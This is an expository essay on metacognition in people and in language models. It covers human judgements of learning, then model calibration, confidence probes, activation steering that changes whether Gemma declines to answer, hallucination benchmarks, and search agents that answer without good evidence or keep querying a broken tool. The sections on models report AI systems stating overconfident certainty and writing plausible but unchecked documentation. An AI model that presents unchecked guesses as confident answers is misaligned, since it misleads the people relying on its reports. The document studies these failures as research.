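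### Not noticing what is missing

A student who tries to recall a Swahili word and can't will notice the failure, but nothing similar alerts them to a fact they have never come across. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 people a hypothetical decision to make. Some received all the relevant information, and others about half of it.

The people with half the information rated it about as adequate as the others rated theirs, and felt just as competent to decide. Their choices depended heavily on which half they had seen, but they expected most other people to choose the same way. Gehlbach and colleagues attribute this to people rarely stopping to ask what they might be missing. The choice was hypothetical, and people with something at stake might look harder for missing information. Even so, the result suggests that feeling well informed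 is a poor guide to how much of the relevant information a person has.

The ideal learner had the same problem when the true hypothesis was missing from its list. A person who keeps studying the same material can also grow more confident without discovering what they are missing.

People can also miss a gap in their skill because they check their work with the same skill. Fraundorf and colleagues give the example of a student who has learned the wrong rules for factoring quadratic equations. The student uses those rules both to get an answer and to check it, so the wrong answer seems right. This is one explanation of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do worst at a task often overestimate their performance the most.

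### When people judge well or gather too much

Still, Fraundorf and colleagues conclude that higher confidence generally goes with a somewhat better chance of being right, whether people are recalling events or answering general knowledge questions. Koriat and Morris Goldsmith tested whether people could use their confidence to decide which questions to answer. Participants lost money for wrong answers but not for leaving a question blank. When later required to answer every question, they did much worse on the ones they had left blank than on the ones they had chosen to answer. In another study, people who could skip test questions tended to skip those they would have got wrong.

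People can also be good at choosing what to study. Metcalfe and Kornell describe a 1972 experiment by Richard Atkinson in which students learning vocabulary picked their own words to practise. They did about as well as students for whom a computer used past answers to pick words they hadn't learned, and much better than students who practised random words. Another program produced even better results by leaving out both the words students already knew and those they were furthest from learning.

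Fraundorf and colleagues report that in laboratory studies, learners who chose what to study generally did better than those who gave every item equal time or followed a standard ranking of difficulty. A meta-analysis of classroom studies, however, found little or no benefit. Most of these comparisons concern which items people study within a session, and a person can choose items well but still misjudge when to end the session. For example, a student may correctly see that "forgery" needs more work than "cloud" without knowing how likely they are to forget either word within a week.

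Dropping items is not always a mistake, either. Kornell and Bjork cite an experiment by Mary Pyc and Katherine Rawson in which a computer decided when to drop each item. The learners did as well as those who kept studying everything, in less time. This suggests that the students in the flashcard experiments were hurt more by when and what they dropped than by dropping itself.

In some tasks, people make the opposite error and gather too much information. Juni, Gureckis and Maloney (2016), in *Information sampling behavior with explicit sampling costs*, rewarded people for touching a hidden circular target on a screen. Before trying to touch it, participants could ask for clues one at a time, stopping whenever they chose. Each clue was a dot that fell at random around the target's centre.

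The best guess is the average position of the dots, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of their number. Four dots give half the error of one, and halving it again takes 16. Each new dot therefore helps less than the last, and eventually another dot isn't worth its price. *Costly information sampling* (2019) reports that when the costs changed in a pointing task of this kind, people adjusted how much they sampled in the right direction, but almost all of them bought more information than the optimal rule called for.

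So people don't have a general tendency to stop early. Several differences between the pointing task and studying could explain the contrast. Participants in the pointing task are told what they give up for another dot, and they benefit from it within seconds. When they miss a target, they can see what better information would have been worth. A student makes the effort now and benefits later, by remembering something they would otherwise have forgotten, which is easy to overlook. No experiment described here changed these features one at a time, so this explanation is a guess.

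### What improves the judgement

The simplest improvement is to wait before judging. In a meta-analysis by Matthew Rhodes and Sarah Tauber, which Fraundorf and colleagues summarise, judgements of learning correlated with later performance at 0.42 when people made them right after study and at 0.75 when they made them after a delay. These correlations measure how well people distinguish what they will remember from what they won't (discrimination), not whether their overall confidence matches their performance (calibration).

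Waiting helps because a word that someone has just read is still active in short-term memory, so it comes to mind easily whether or not it will last. After a few minutes of doing something else, the person has to retrieve the word from long-term memory, as they will on the later test. Trying to retrieve it therefore gives them better evidence of whether they will remember it than the feeling of having just read it. For the same reason, the learner should see only the question when making the judgement. If the answer is visible, they don't have to retrieve it, and it feels easy again.

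Part of the improvement may occur because judging a memory changes it. A student who tries to recall a word and succeeds will rate it highly, and Karpicke found that successful recall also makes the student more likely to remember the word later. This helps the student learn, but it means that the 0.75 may overstate how well people can assess a memory without affecting it.

Self-testing works in much the same way, since people try to use what they know instead of relying on a feeling that they know it. *Metamemory monitoring and control following retrieval practice for text* describes two experiments in which people read passages about regions of the world and then either reread them or practised recalling them. Those who practised recall predicted their later performance more accurately. Both groups used their predictions to decide how long to restudy each text, but the restudy helped more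 after recall practice. Four in five of the students in Kornell and Bjork's second experiment said they had tested themselves with the cards, which may be one reason their predictions were so good.

The kind of judgment people make after a test also affects how well they identify which items need more study. *Learners Ability to Decide What Not to Study* compared people who predicted whether they would recall an item in future with people who rated their confidence in the answer they had just given. Those who rated their confidence did better. Rating an answer is easier because people only have to judge whether it was right, while predicting recall also requires guessing whether they will forget the item.

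Many students, however, don't use self-testing in a way that would help. *Metacognitive strategies in student learning* surveyed students and found that most repeatedly reread their notes or textbook, while relatively few practised recall. Those who do test themselves tend to drop an item after getting it right once. Ariel and Karpicke (2018) attribute this to students seeing self-testing as a way of measuring what they know. Students who see it that way have no reason to retest an item they got right, but they would have one if they saw each test as a way of strengthening memory.

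Feedback should help by showing learners where their confidence doesn't match their results. Someone who is 80% confident in each of 20 answers but gets only 12 right has a reason to lower future ratings. But seeing the right answer can also mislead learners. Kornell and Bjork suggest that some students stopped studying words they had never recalled because, once they saw the answer, they felt they had known it all along. Writing an answer down before checking it makes this mistake less likely, but some of their students made it even though they had typed their answers.

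Seeing their own test results is often not enough to correct people's underlying error. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (judgements of learning) reviews experiments in which people took memory tests and still misjudged individual items in the same ways, for example by believing that larger type helps. One likely reason is that learners can tell from a total score that their predictions were too high, but not which cue misled them. Warnings also have limited effect. Fraundorf and colleagues describe experiments in which people were told to disregard how easy the material felt, but could only partly do so.

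These difficulties are a reason to change the rule students use to stop studying, rather than try to correct their feelings about what they have learned. Kornell and Bjork recommend that students who drop flashcards return to them later, perhaps at steadily longer intervals. Students can follow this advice without getting better at predicting what they will remember. Each return is a delayed self-test, which shows them which words they have forgotten and strengthens their memory of the rest.

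## Do language models know what they know?

Language models can partly judge what they know, but not as well as the tone of their answers suggests. Signals inside a model often separate the answers it will get right from those it will get wrong. The confidence percentage a model states when asked is usually less reliable, and on unfamiliar topics even the internal signals fail to flag mistakes that the model makes every time. The clearest evidence comes from single questions with nothing to look up, because the model then has only the knowledge in its weights to judge.

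### How researchers measure a model's confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If a multiple-choice question ends with "Answer:", a researcher can read the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" and treat the largest as the model's confidence. These raw probabilities can be far too extreme, so researchers often rescale them. The model turns its raw scores, z, into probabilities with a function called softmax, and temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant first:

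confidence = largest value of softmax(z ÷ τ)

The researcher picks the τ that gives the smallest calibration error on a separate set of questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that the best value for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 4.1. At that value, a raw probability of 99% on one of four options, with the rest spread evenly over the other three, falls to 57%.

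Token probabilities are harder to use with longer answers, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but have different probabilities. Some companies also keep these probabilities private. A researcher can instead ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often the model gives the same answer. Twenty answers take twenty times the computation of one, and someone has to decide which of them agree.

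The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is, which works with any model and gives a number anyone can understand. The most demanding is to train a probe, a small statistical model that uses the numbers inside the language model as it processes a question to predict whether the answer will be right. Training a probe requires access to the language model's weights and many questions with known answers, and the probe may not work on questions unlike those.

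### The 2022 results and what has changed

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the prompt had a suitable format. For open questions, they had a model write an answer and then judge the probability that the answer was true. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. These estimates worked well on the kinds of question used in training and partly carried over to new kinds, but were poorly calibrated there. The estimates also rose when the prompt included a relevant text, as they should if a learner is to use them to decide whether it still needs to read.

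Since then, developers have made it routine to train models on human ratings of their answers. Liu and colleagues report that this can alter both a model's internal probabilities and how those probabilities relate to what it writes. In studies they review, leading models often failed to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, even with prompts designed to help. For example, a model might write "definitely" even though its answer changes between attempts. Another study they describe found that long reasoning improved models' answers but made the models worse at judging which answers were right.

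Because the companies behind many leading models release neither weights nor token probabilities, researchers increasingly rely on models' self-reports. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 38 kinds of task, such as coding, science and translation. After each attempt, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things such as the effort the task took and its own ability. The models were generally overconfident.

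Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Using each model's best rating instead of confidence raised the average AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points. Some of that gain may be luck, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, but effort and ability outperformed confidence too regularly for luck to explain it all. Effort was most useful on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were most useful on recall tasks.

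Students who take effort as a sign of poor learning often mislead themselves, but a model did tend to fail when it rated its effort as high. This doesn't mean that the model measured its own effort, because anyone who read a question that looked hard would give it a high rating.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a model learns when it is trained to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it, an idea from Kadavath. They gave ten small open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning first, so the questions mainly tested their knowledge. Yax and colleagues defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They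 then attached a probe to each model and trained the two together to predict that probability. They trained on about 90% of the questions and tested on the rest, which covered different topics.

Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no relation to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every set of questions. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of training, because the first correlation uses the models' stated percentages and the second uses a probe. A probe fitted to the models before this training would have shown how much of the information was already there. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so anyone using this method would need one copy to answer and another to judge.

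Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, which they call output consistency. This is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right:

consistency = 1 − H(p) ÷ log M

Here M is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If a model assigns 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the 97% option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

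On medical topics left out of training, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and at 0.81 with its accuracy. The predictions were close to its actual accuracy on questions it nearly always got right, but much too high on many questions where it reliably picked the same wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the score for guessing among four options, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

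In arithmetic, the same model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy but only 0.84 with its consistency, probably because the test questions closely resembled the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic made predictions about science and medicine, the predictions again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar in meaning to the training questions.

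Yax and colleagues distinguish between what a model can detect from its own state and what it has learned about its track record. It can detect how consistent its answers are on any question, even on a new topic. But if it is consistently wrong about tropical diseases, it can discover this only from earlier answers on the topic that have been marked, and an outside observer with the same record would discover it too.

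Consistency is still useful because when a model knows a subject well, the answer it always gives is usually right. On the medical questions, predictions that closely followed consistency correlated at 0.81 with accuracy. But consistency doesn't guard against a false belief that the model holds firmly, for the same reason that drawing more samples doesn't correct one. Training on more topics might help with those topics, although these experiments used small, compressed models and can't show how far a much larger one would generalise.

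People have the same weakness, as Koriat showed with questions that most people get wrong in the same way. Yax and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment on visual judgements by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian. In that experiment, people's confidence was more closely related to how likely they were to repeat an answer than to whether it was right.

### Do models act on their confidence?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave a model the option not to answer to test whether its confidence affects what it does.

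The researchers first asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. It got 64% right. On a different set of questions, confidence measured this way distinguished right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.90). The researchers then asked the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, mostly those on which its confidence had been lower. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

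Kumaran and colleagues checked whether something other than confidence could explain which questions the language model declined. They measured each question's difficulty, its wording and subject matter, and how closely it matched text retrieved from an outside source. In a statistical model that included all of these, confidence had about nine times as large an effect as any other factor.

However, declining raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 64% when it had to answer every question to 69% on the questions it chose to answer. With an AUROC of 0.90, declining the 57% of questions on which it was least confident should have raised its accuracy on the rest to about 94%, according to a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped distributions of confidence. The prompt may partly explain the gap, because it wrongly warned that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o may therefore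 have been looking for flawed questions as well as judging what it knew.

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues needed to alter a model's confidence directly. GPT-4o's internals are closed to outsiders, so they used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25, its chosen answer had been much more probable than declining, and on the other 25 the gap had been small. They subtracted Gemma's average internal activity on the second group from its average on the first. They could then add this difference to Gemma's activity on 500 new questions, or subtract it, a technique called activation steering.

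Gemma declined to answer 28% of these questions without intervention, 7.0% under the strongest push towards confidence, and 66.5% under the strongest push away from it. The effect was largest around the middle of the network, well before the layers that produce the answer. So the internal pattern influences whether Gemma answers, rather than merely reflecting a decision made elsewhere.

It is less clear that the pattern represents confidence in being right. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions partly by the probability that Gemma gave to declining. A pattern made from questions chosen this way would probably shift probability between declining and answering, regardless of what it represented. In a follow-up analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in how Gemma used that confidence, but their measure of confidence also includes the probability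 of declining.

Gemma's accuracy is another reason to doubt that steering lowered its confidence in being right. If it had, the questions Gemma still answered should have been the ones it knew best. But Gemma got 59% of its answers right when steered most strongly away from confidence, only five points more than when steered most strongly towards it, even though the share of questions it answered fell from 93% to a third.

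In a final experiment, they told models to answer only if they were more than a certain percentage sure, ranging from 0 to 100. GPT-4o declined more often as the required level rose, and its earlier confidence still helped predict which questions it declined. But it was much more cautious than instructed. When told to answer if it was more than 46% sure, it declined about half the time on questions where its measured confidence was 80%. Raising the required level by ten points made its answers only about one point more accurate.

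Models also differed greatly in how readily they declined. When no confidence level was required, DeepSeek's model declined 82% of the questions and Gemma 27%. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4%, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis, so their conclusion applies only to models that decline more readily. Gemma hardly responded to the wording that worked for GPT-4o in the last experiment. Of 20 rewordings, 13 made it decline more than 80% of the questions when the required level was 100%. A developer can't assume that telling a model to stop at a given level of confidence will make it do so.

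### Inside knowledge or a good guess?

A model could predict its own performance in two ways. It might detect something in its own workings, which researchers call privileged access, or it might reason from facts an outsider could also use, such as models' tendency to get obscure dates wrong.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compares models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they actually do. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a maths problem correctly, answering 623. Both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to the problem would not change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

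Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about its own habits. It estimated a 92% chance that it would use at least one of Python's common built-in functions in a certain program, mainly because it expected to use one called max. It did so in one of five attempts. In the other four, it used a method it had mentioned but thought unlikely.

A high score on such predictions can mean little. If an edit changes a model's answer only 5% of the time, a model that always predicts "no change" will be right 95% of the time, regardless of the particular case. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much each model improved on a simple rule of that kind. Current models beat the rule but still had plenty of room to improve, and some smaller models beat several leading ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answer.

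Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for correct predictions, improved the overall scores of three open models. Zeng and colleagues then had models predict each other's behaviour. If Llama had privileged access, it should have predicted itself better than Qwen could, but Qwen sometimes did better. This shows that accurate self-prediction isn't proof of privileged access, though Llama may still have it, since Qwen may be better at prediction in general. When Qwen was paired with OpenAI's GPT-OSS, models did have an advantage in predicting themselves.

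Other experiments give limited evidence that models have real access to their internal states. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and the model could report it, but not reliably. In another, models could report or control only a small part of their internal activity. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, could describe how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can.

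People judge their memories from cues such as how quickly an answer comes to mind. Other people can't feel this cue, but they can partly measure it with a stopwatch. A model's consistency in answering a question is a similar cue. The model can use it before answering, while an outsider has to ask the question many times to measure it. This is faster and more convenient for the model, but it doesn't help the model judge any better than the outsider whether its beliefs are true.

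### How often do current models answer wrongly instead of declining?

Most tests give no credit for leaving a question blank, which encourages models to guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience* to penalise wrong guesses. The test has factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. A model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it.

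In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis released a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its net score was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer instead of declining on about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right. These figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

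Fable answered more questions correctly, but Gemini gave fewer wrong answers. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right, so some of Fable's wrong answers may have been reasonable guesses. If mistakes mattered more, so that each wrong answer lost four points instead of one, Gemini would score about 40 and Fable about −20.

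Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, the share of misses on which a model answers wrongly instead of declining, can also mislead when taken alone. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in an earlier version of the test, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined almost everything. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the new version, 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right.

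Leading models have improved on both counts. In Artificial Analysis's results from before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right and had a net score of 20, which means it got about 37% wrong. Fable 5.1 later got 67% right and about 24% wrong on the same version of the test. Fable knew more, and it gave wrong answers to a smaller share of the questions it didn't get right, about 73% compared with 86% for GPT-5.5.

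Newer models aren't always more cautious, though. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model's release, compares Claude Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on factual questions asked without reference material. The newer model declined less often and gave more right answers, but it also gave more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, but did not name the test. We can't tell how much of the fall reflects better self-knowledge without knowing how many questions Astra declined or got right.

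These tests count right answers, wrong answers and refusals, so they don't measure calibration. Cao and colleagues measured it in slightly older models and found large differences between them.

Models may judge themselves better when they predict events in the world. In experiments reported by Liu and colleagues, some commercial models were better than people at telling which of their own predictions would come true, for example when picking the winners of American football games.

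These experiments tended to use fewer than 50 examples, so the result may not hold more widely. It may arise because a model has read about thousands of football games and can estimate how often the favourite wins, but has usually seen no comparable record of its own answers about, say, tropical diseases. If so, models should judge themselves best on topics where they have seen their own answers marked, as the models trained by Yax and colleagues did in arithmetic.

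## Do AI agents recognise when their evidence is sufficient?

AI agents often recognise that a search result is useless or that a request leaves something out, but they seldom use these judgements to decide when to stop. Some answer before they have found good evidence, while others keep querying a source long after they have judged it worthless. Which error an agent makes seems to depend on whether it has found something that looks like an answer, and on how its instructions and software handle stopping.

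### Answering without good evidence

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* introduced SeekBench, which checks each step of a search agent's work instead of only its final answer. Experts labelled 190 runs, and a language model labelled about 28,500 more in the same way. All the agents were built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and answered factual questions from seven existing test sets.

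The evidence state is a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the results of a search. A judge model gives one point if the results seem to contain the answer and one point if they are clear. Results about two different films with the same title, for example, are not clear. Only a score of 2 counts as good evidence. Agents trained by reinforcement learning were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, and 8.4% of the time when they had no supporting evidence.

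This training made agents less likely to answer without good evidence, but more likely to fail to answer when they had it. The base model answered without ever reaching good evidence in 63.1% of runs, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents. It failed to answer despite having good evidence in 3.0% of runs, compared with 8.5% for the trained agents. Among the trained agents, Search-R1 had the lowest rate of the first error (22.6%) and the highest rate of the second (18.7%).

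The 35.3% may be too low, because the judge compares the results with the agent's search, not with the user's whole question. If the question is where a film's director was born, an agent can reach state 2 by finding the director's name. An agent might also be right to answer without evidence if it already knows the answer. The researchers reduced this problem by removing questions that agents had answered correctly without searching.

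*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher figure from SeekBench, that trained agents answered too early in 76.5% of runs. Both figures are in the 2025 version of the SeekBench paper, but they can't be shares of the same runs. If they were, the two counts should be equal, because an answer ends the run and an agent that answers before reaching good evidence never reaches it.

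The 35.3% is a share of all runs. The paper doesn't define the 76.5%, but it is probably a share of the runs without good evidence, because it appears in an analysis that separates those runs from the rest. If so, about 46% of runs never reached good evidence, and the agents answered anyway in about three-quarters of those. The 35.3% would then be the better estimate of how often the agents answered too soon, while the 76.5% would show how often they answered when they lacked good evidence.

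Larger and newer agents also stop investigating too soon. Liu, Silva and colleagues asked seven agents, including ones running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to update an open-source program's documentation in response to either a change to the program or a report of a gap in the documentation. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent found related material but didn't open the file or test that would have settled the matter, and wrote something plausible instead. In 30.1%, it edited the first suitable page and left other affected pages out of date. Some submissions had both faults.

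In one case, a change to the program Jujutsu altered the type of value that three functions return. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the documentation for two of them but not the third.

These agents were not simply saving effort. The length of a run had no clear relationship to the kind of mistake, and agents worked no harder on difficult items than on easy ones. An agent can stop investigating early and then spend a long time polishing an incomplete account, so a long run does not show that the search was thorough. The rates should be treated with some caution because the researchers looked for causes after finding a fault, and in hindsight the unread file looks like an obvious one to open. Nearly every submission had some fault, so there were few good ones for comparison.

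### When the search tool stops working

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied the opposite error with a search tool they could break on purpose. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the two facts needed to answer it. The agent could take up to eight actions, each a search, a keyword lookup or an answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph belonging to a different question.

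The tool worked throughout some runs and failed throughout others. It could also recover after one, two or three failures, or break after two working results. An agent that gave up at the first useless result would miss the evidence whenever the tool recovered, while one that never gave up would waste all its actions if the tool didn't recover.

After each result, Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation and asked the agent, in the copy, whether the result was useful or useless. The original conversation didn't include this exchange, so the question couldn't affect what the agent did next. In other copies, they asked the agent to estimate its chances of success if it continued and if it answered immediately. They could then compare the agent's judgements, estimates and actions.

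The seven agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of them also recognised a paragraph with a needed fact as useful at least 77% of the time, so they weren't calling everything useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered one question out of 292.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also answered only one of the 284 questions on which it reached this point. When the researchers made it answer all of them, it got 114 (40%) right, using its memory and whatever it had worked out along the way.

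The agents might have kept searching because they expected the next search to work. Qwen3-8B did overestimate its chances if it continued, which may partly explain why it kept searching. Misjudgement doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. In Nelson and Narens's terms, Llama's monitoring favoured stopping, but its control usually didn't act on this.

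### Comparing agents at the same step

An agent that answers after five useless results may be responding to the results, or it may answer after five steps whatever they return. When a tool fails from the start, these explanations are hard to tell apart because every step adds another useless result. In a simulation, an agent that stopped based only on the number of steps scored highly on the researchers' original test of whether stopping followed the evidence.

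So Zhang and colleagues compared decisions made at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results and judged them all useless. In another run, it has also seen five results, and the latest was useless, but the second was useful. An agent that uses its judgements should be readier to give up on the tool in the first run. Their measure is the difference between two probabilities:

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

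An agent that decides when to stop based only on how many steps it has taken scores zero, because the step is the same in both cases. A positive score means the agent stops when useless results accumulate, and a negative score means it tends to answer after finding something useful.

All four open models scored below zero without intervention. A negative score may not be a fault, since useful evidence is a good reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of earlier useful evidence from the effect of a run of useless results. Each further useless result made the three smaller models one or two percentage points less likely to answer, when it should have made them more likely to.

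The scores under four sets of conditions were as follows.

| Model | Left alone | Told the number of actions | Told the stopping rule | Stopping rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

The pattern held on 300 new questions, for which the researchers had registered their predictions beforehand. It also held when the failing tool returned on-topic paragraphs that didn't contain the answer. The agents found these harder to recognise as useless, but they still mostly did so and mostly kept searching.

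### Telling agents to stop

The original instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong. An agent that knew neither had some reason to keep searching, so Zhang and colleagues tried adding both facts.

Telling the agents about the limit and showing them a counter made the smaller models answer, but mostly on the last available action. When the limit rose from eight actions to sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth to answer, making about twice as many searches with a failing tool and getting no more questions right.

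Allowing models to answer from memory hardly changed how two of the smaller ones behaved. Qwen3-8B answered sooner, but it did so regardless of the evidence. On 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real results.

The researchers also wrote the stopping rule into the instructions, telling agents to answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, and the other two open models didn't. When each search carried a penalty, the smaller models still waited until the deadline to answer. Even when agents saw a running count of the results they had judged useless at every step, they didn't stop in response to it.

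Taking the decision about when to answer away from the agents improved their results. The harness, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, counted the agent's useless judgements and removed every option except answering after five in a row. The positive scores in the last column of the table therefore follow from this rule. Success at answering the questions is a better test, and averaged over the six patterns of failure and recovery, it rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, with Haiku going from 50.1% to 59.8%. Raising the limit to sixteen actions didn't change when the agents answered.

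The rule only corrects over-searching, but Qwen2.5-7B tended to answer too early. Its success rate was 23.7% with the rule, 32.8% when it was told the number of actions instead, and 37.5% with both, compared with 19.2% with neither.

Some of the benefit probably came from making the agents answer at all, regardless of the evidence. Replacing the agents' judgements with "useless" labels, given just as often but at random steps, lowered success by only 1.1 to 2.9 points. A crude program that counted the words a result shared with the question did about as well as the agents' own judgements. The program may not match the agents' judgements with real tools, whose failures can be much harder to spot than an irrelevant paragraph.

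The rule of five also suited this tool, which either recovered after at most three failures or never recovered. With a tool that took longer to recover, an agent following the same rule could give up just before the tool worked again. The scoring also gave no credit for admitting that the search had failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 60% of the questions it was made to answer, so if wrong answers had serious consequences, it would have done better to stop searching and say that it didn't know.

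Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception, because useless results did move it towards stopping. Zhang and colleagues compared its behaviour at the same step when a tool had failed from the start and when it had failed from the third result. The model was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start (margin of error 5 to 18). Without the enforced rule, however, it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

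Enforcing the rule raised Sonnet's success with a failing tool from 40% to 51%. The average gain across all six patterns was 2.2 points, which could be chance because the researchers tested the rule on only 100 questions. They didn't test any of OpenAI's or Google's commercial models, so it isn't clear whether other leading models share Sonnet's partial ability.

### What decides which error appears?

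An ideal learner stops searching when it has enough evidence to act or when more searching isn't worth the effort. The agents in these experiments seem to apply the first criterion loosely and hardly use the second. They stop when they find a plausible answer, often without checking it, and keep searching if they don't find one.

That would explain why the documentation agents stopped too soon, after finding a suitable page early, and why Zhang and colleagues' agents kept calling a broken tool that gave them nothing. In Metcalfe and Kornell's model, students instead stop when progress seems to stall.

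No experiment has tested this explanation directly by varying only how plausible an early result looks. It also can't fully explain the errors, because the same model can make either one depending on its settings. When the tool kept failing, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 11% of questions with its reasoning mode off and 97% with it on. This mode makes the model reason at length before acting. The higher rate seems better if the tool never recovers, but when the tool began working again after two failures, the model with reasoning on had already answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

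Using the same broken tool, Search-R1, the slowest agent to answer in SeekBench, stopped too early on some questions and searched too long on others. It answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until it ran out of actions on 45%. A developer who sees an agent stop too early on one task therefore can't assume it will do so on another, and telling it to search more could make matters worse.

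### Knowing when to stop reading

Language models show clearer signs of recognising when they have enough information when the task is to read a supplied text. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model can tell, partway through a text, that it has the information to answer a question, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know When to Stop Reading*.

An earlier version of their paper, *Knowing When to Stop* (2025), describes how they looked for a signal inside the model. The model reads a text in growing portions, and a probe tries to predict from its internal activity whether the portion so far is sufficient. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head, one of the many components that control which earlier words a model draws on. If x is the list of numbers a head produces, the probe's estimate is

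P(sufficient) = σ(θ · x)

Training sets the weights θ, and the function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. In Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, a minority of the attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, predicted sufficiency much better than the others. A program that monitors those heads can stop the reading early and save computation.

This is compatible with what Zhang and colleagues found. In both cases, the model contains information about how useful its evidence is, and a program outside the model uses that information to decide when to stop. Neither result shows that the model would stop at the right point by itself.

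Reading is also easier than searching, because the text comes in a fixed order and the model doesn't have to choose where to look. More importantly, a signal of sufficiency only helps when the answer can be found. If the search tool is broken, an accurate signal would always read "not enough yet", and an agent that relied on it alone would search forever. The agent would also need to estimate separately whether the tool would ever help.

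### Requests that leave something out

Sometimes an agent can get the missing information only from the user. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous in similar ways.

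Most of the models correctly identified roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But they nearly always answered when simply given the question. Even the models that asked for clarification most often, which were from the Claude family, did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

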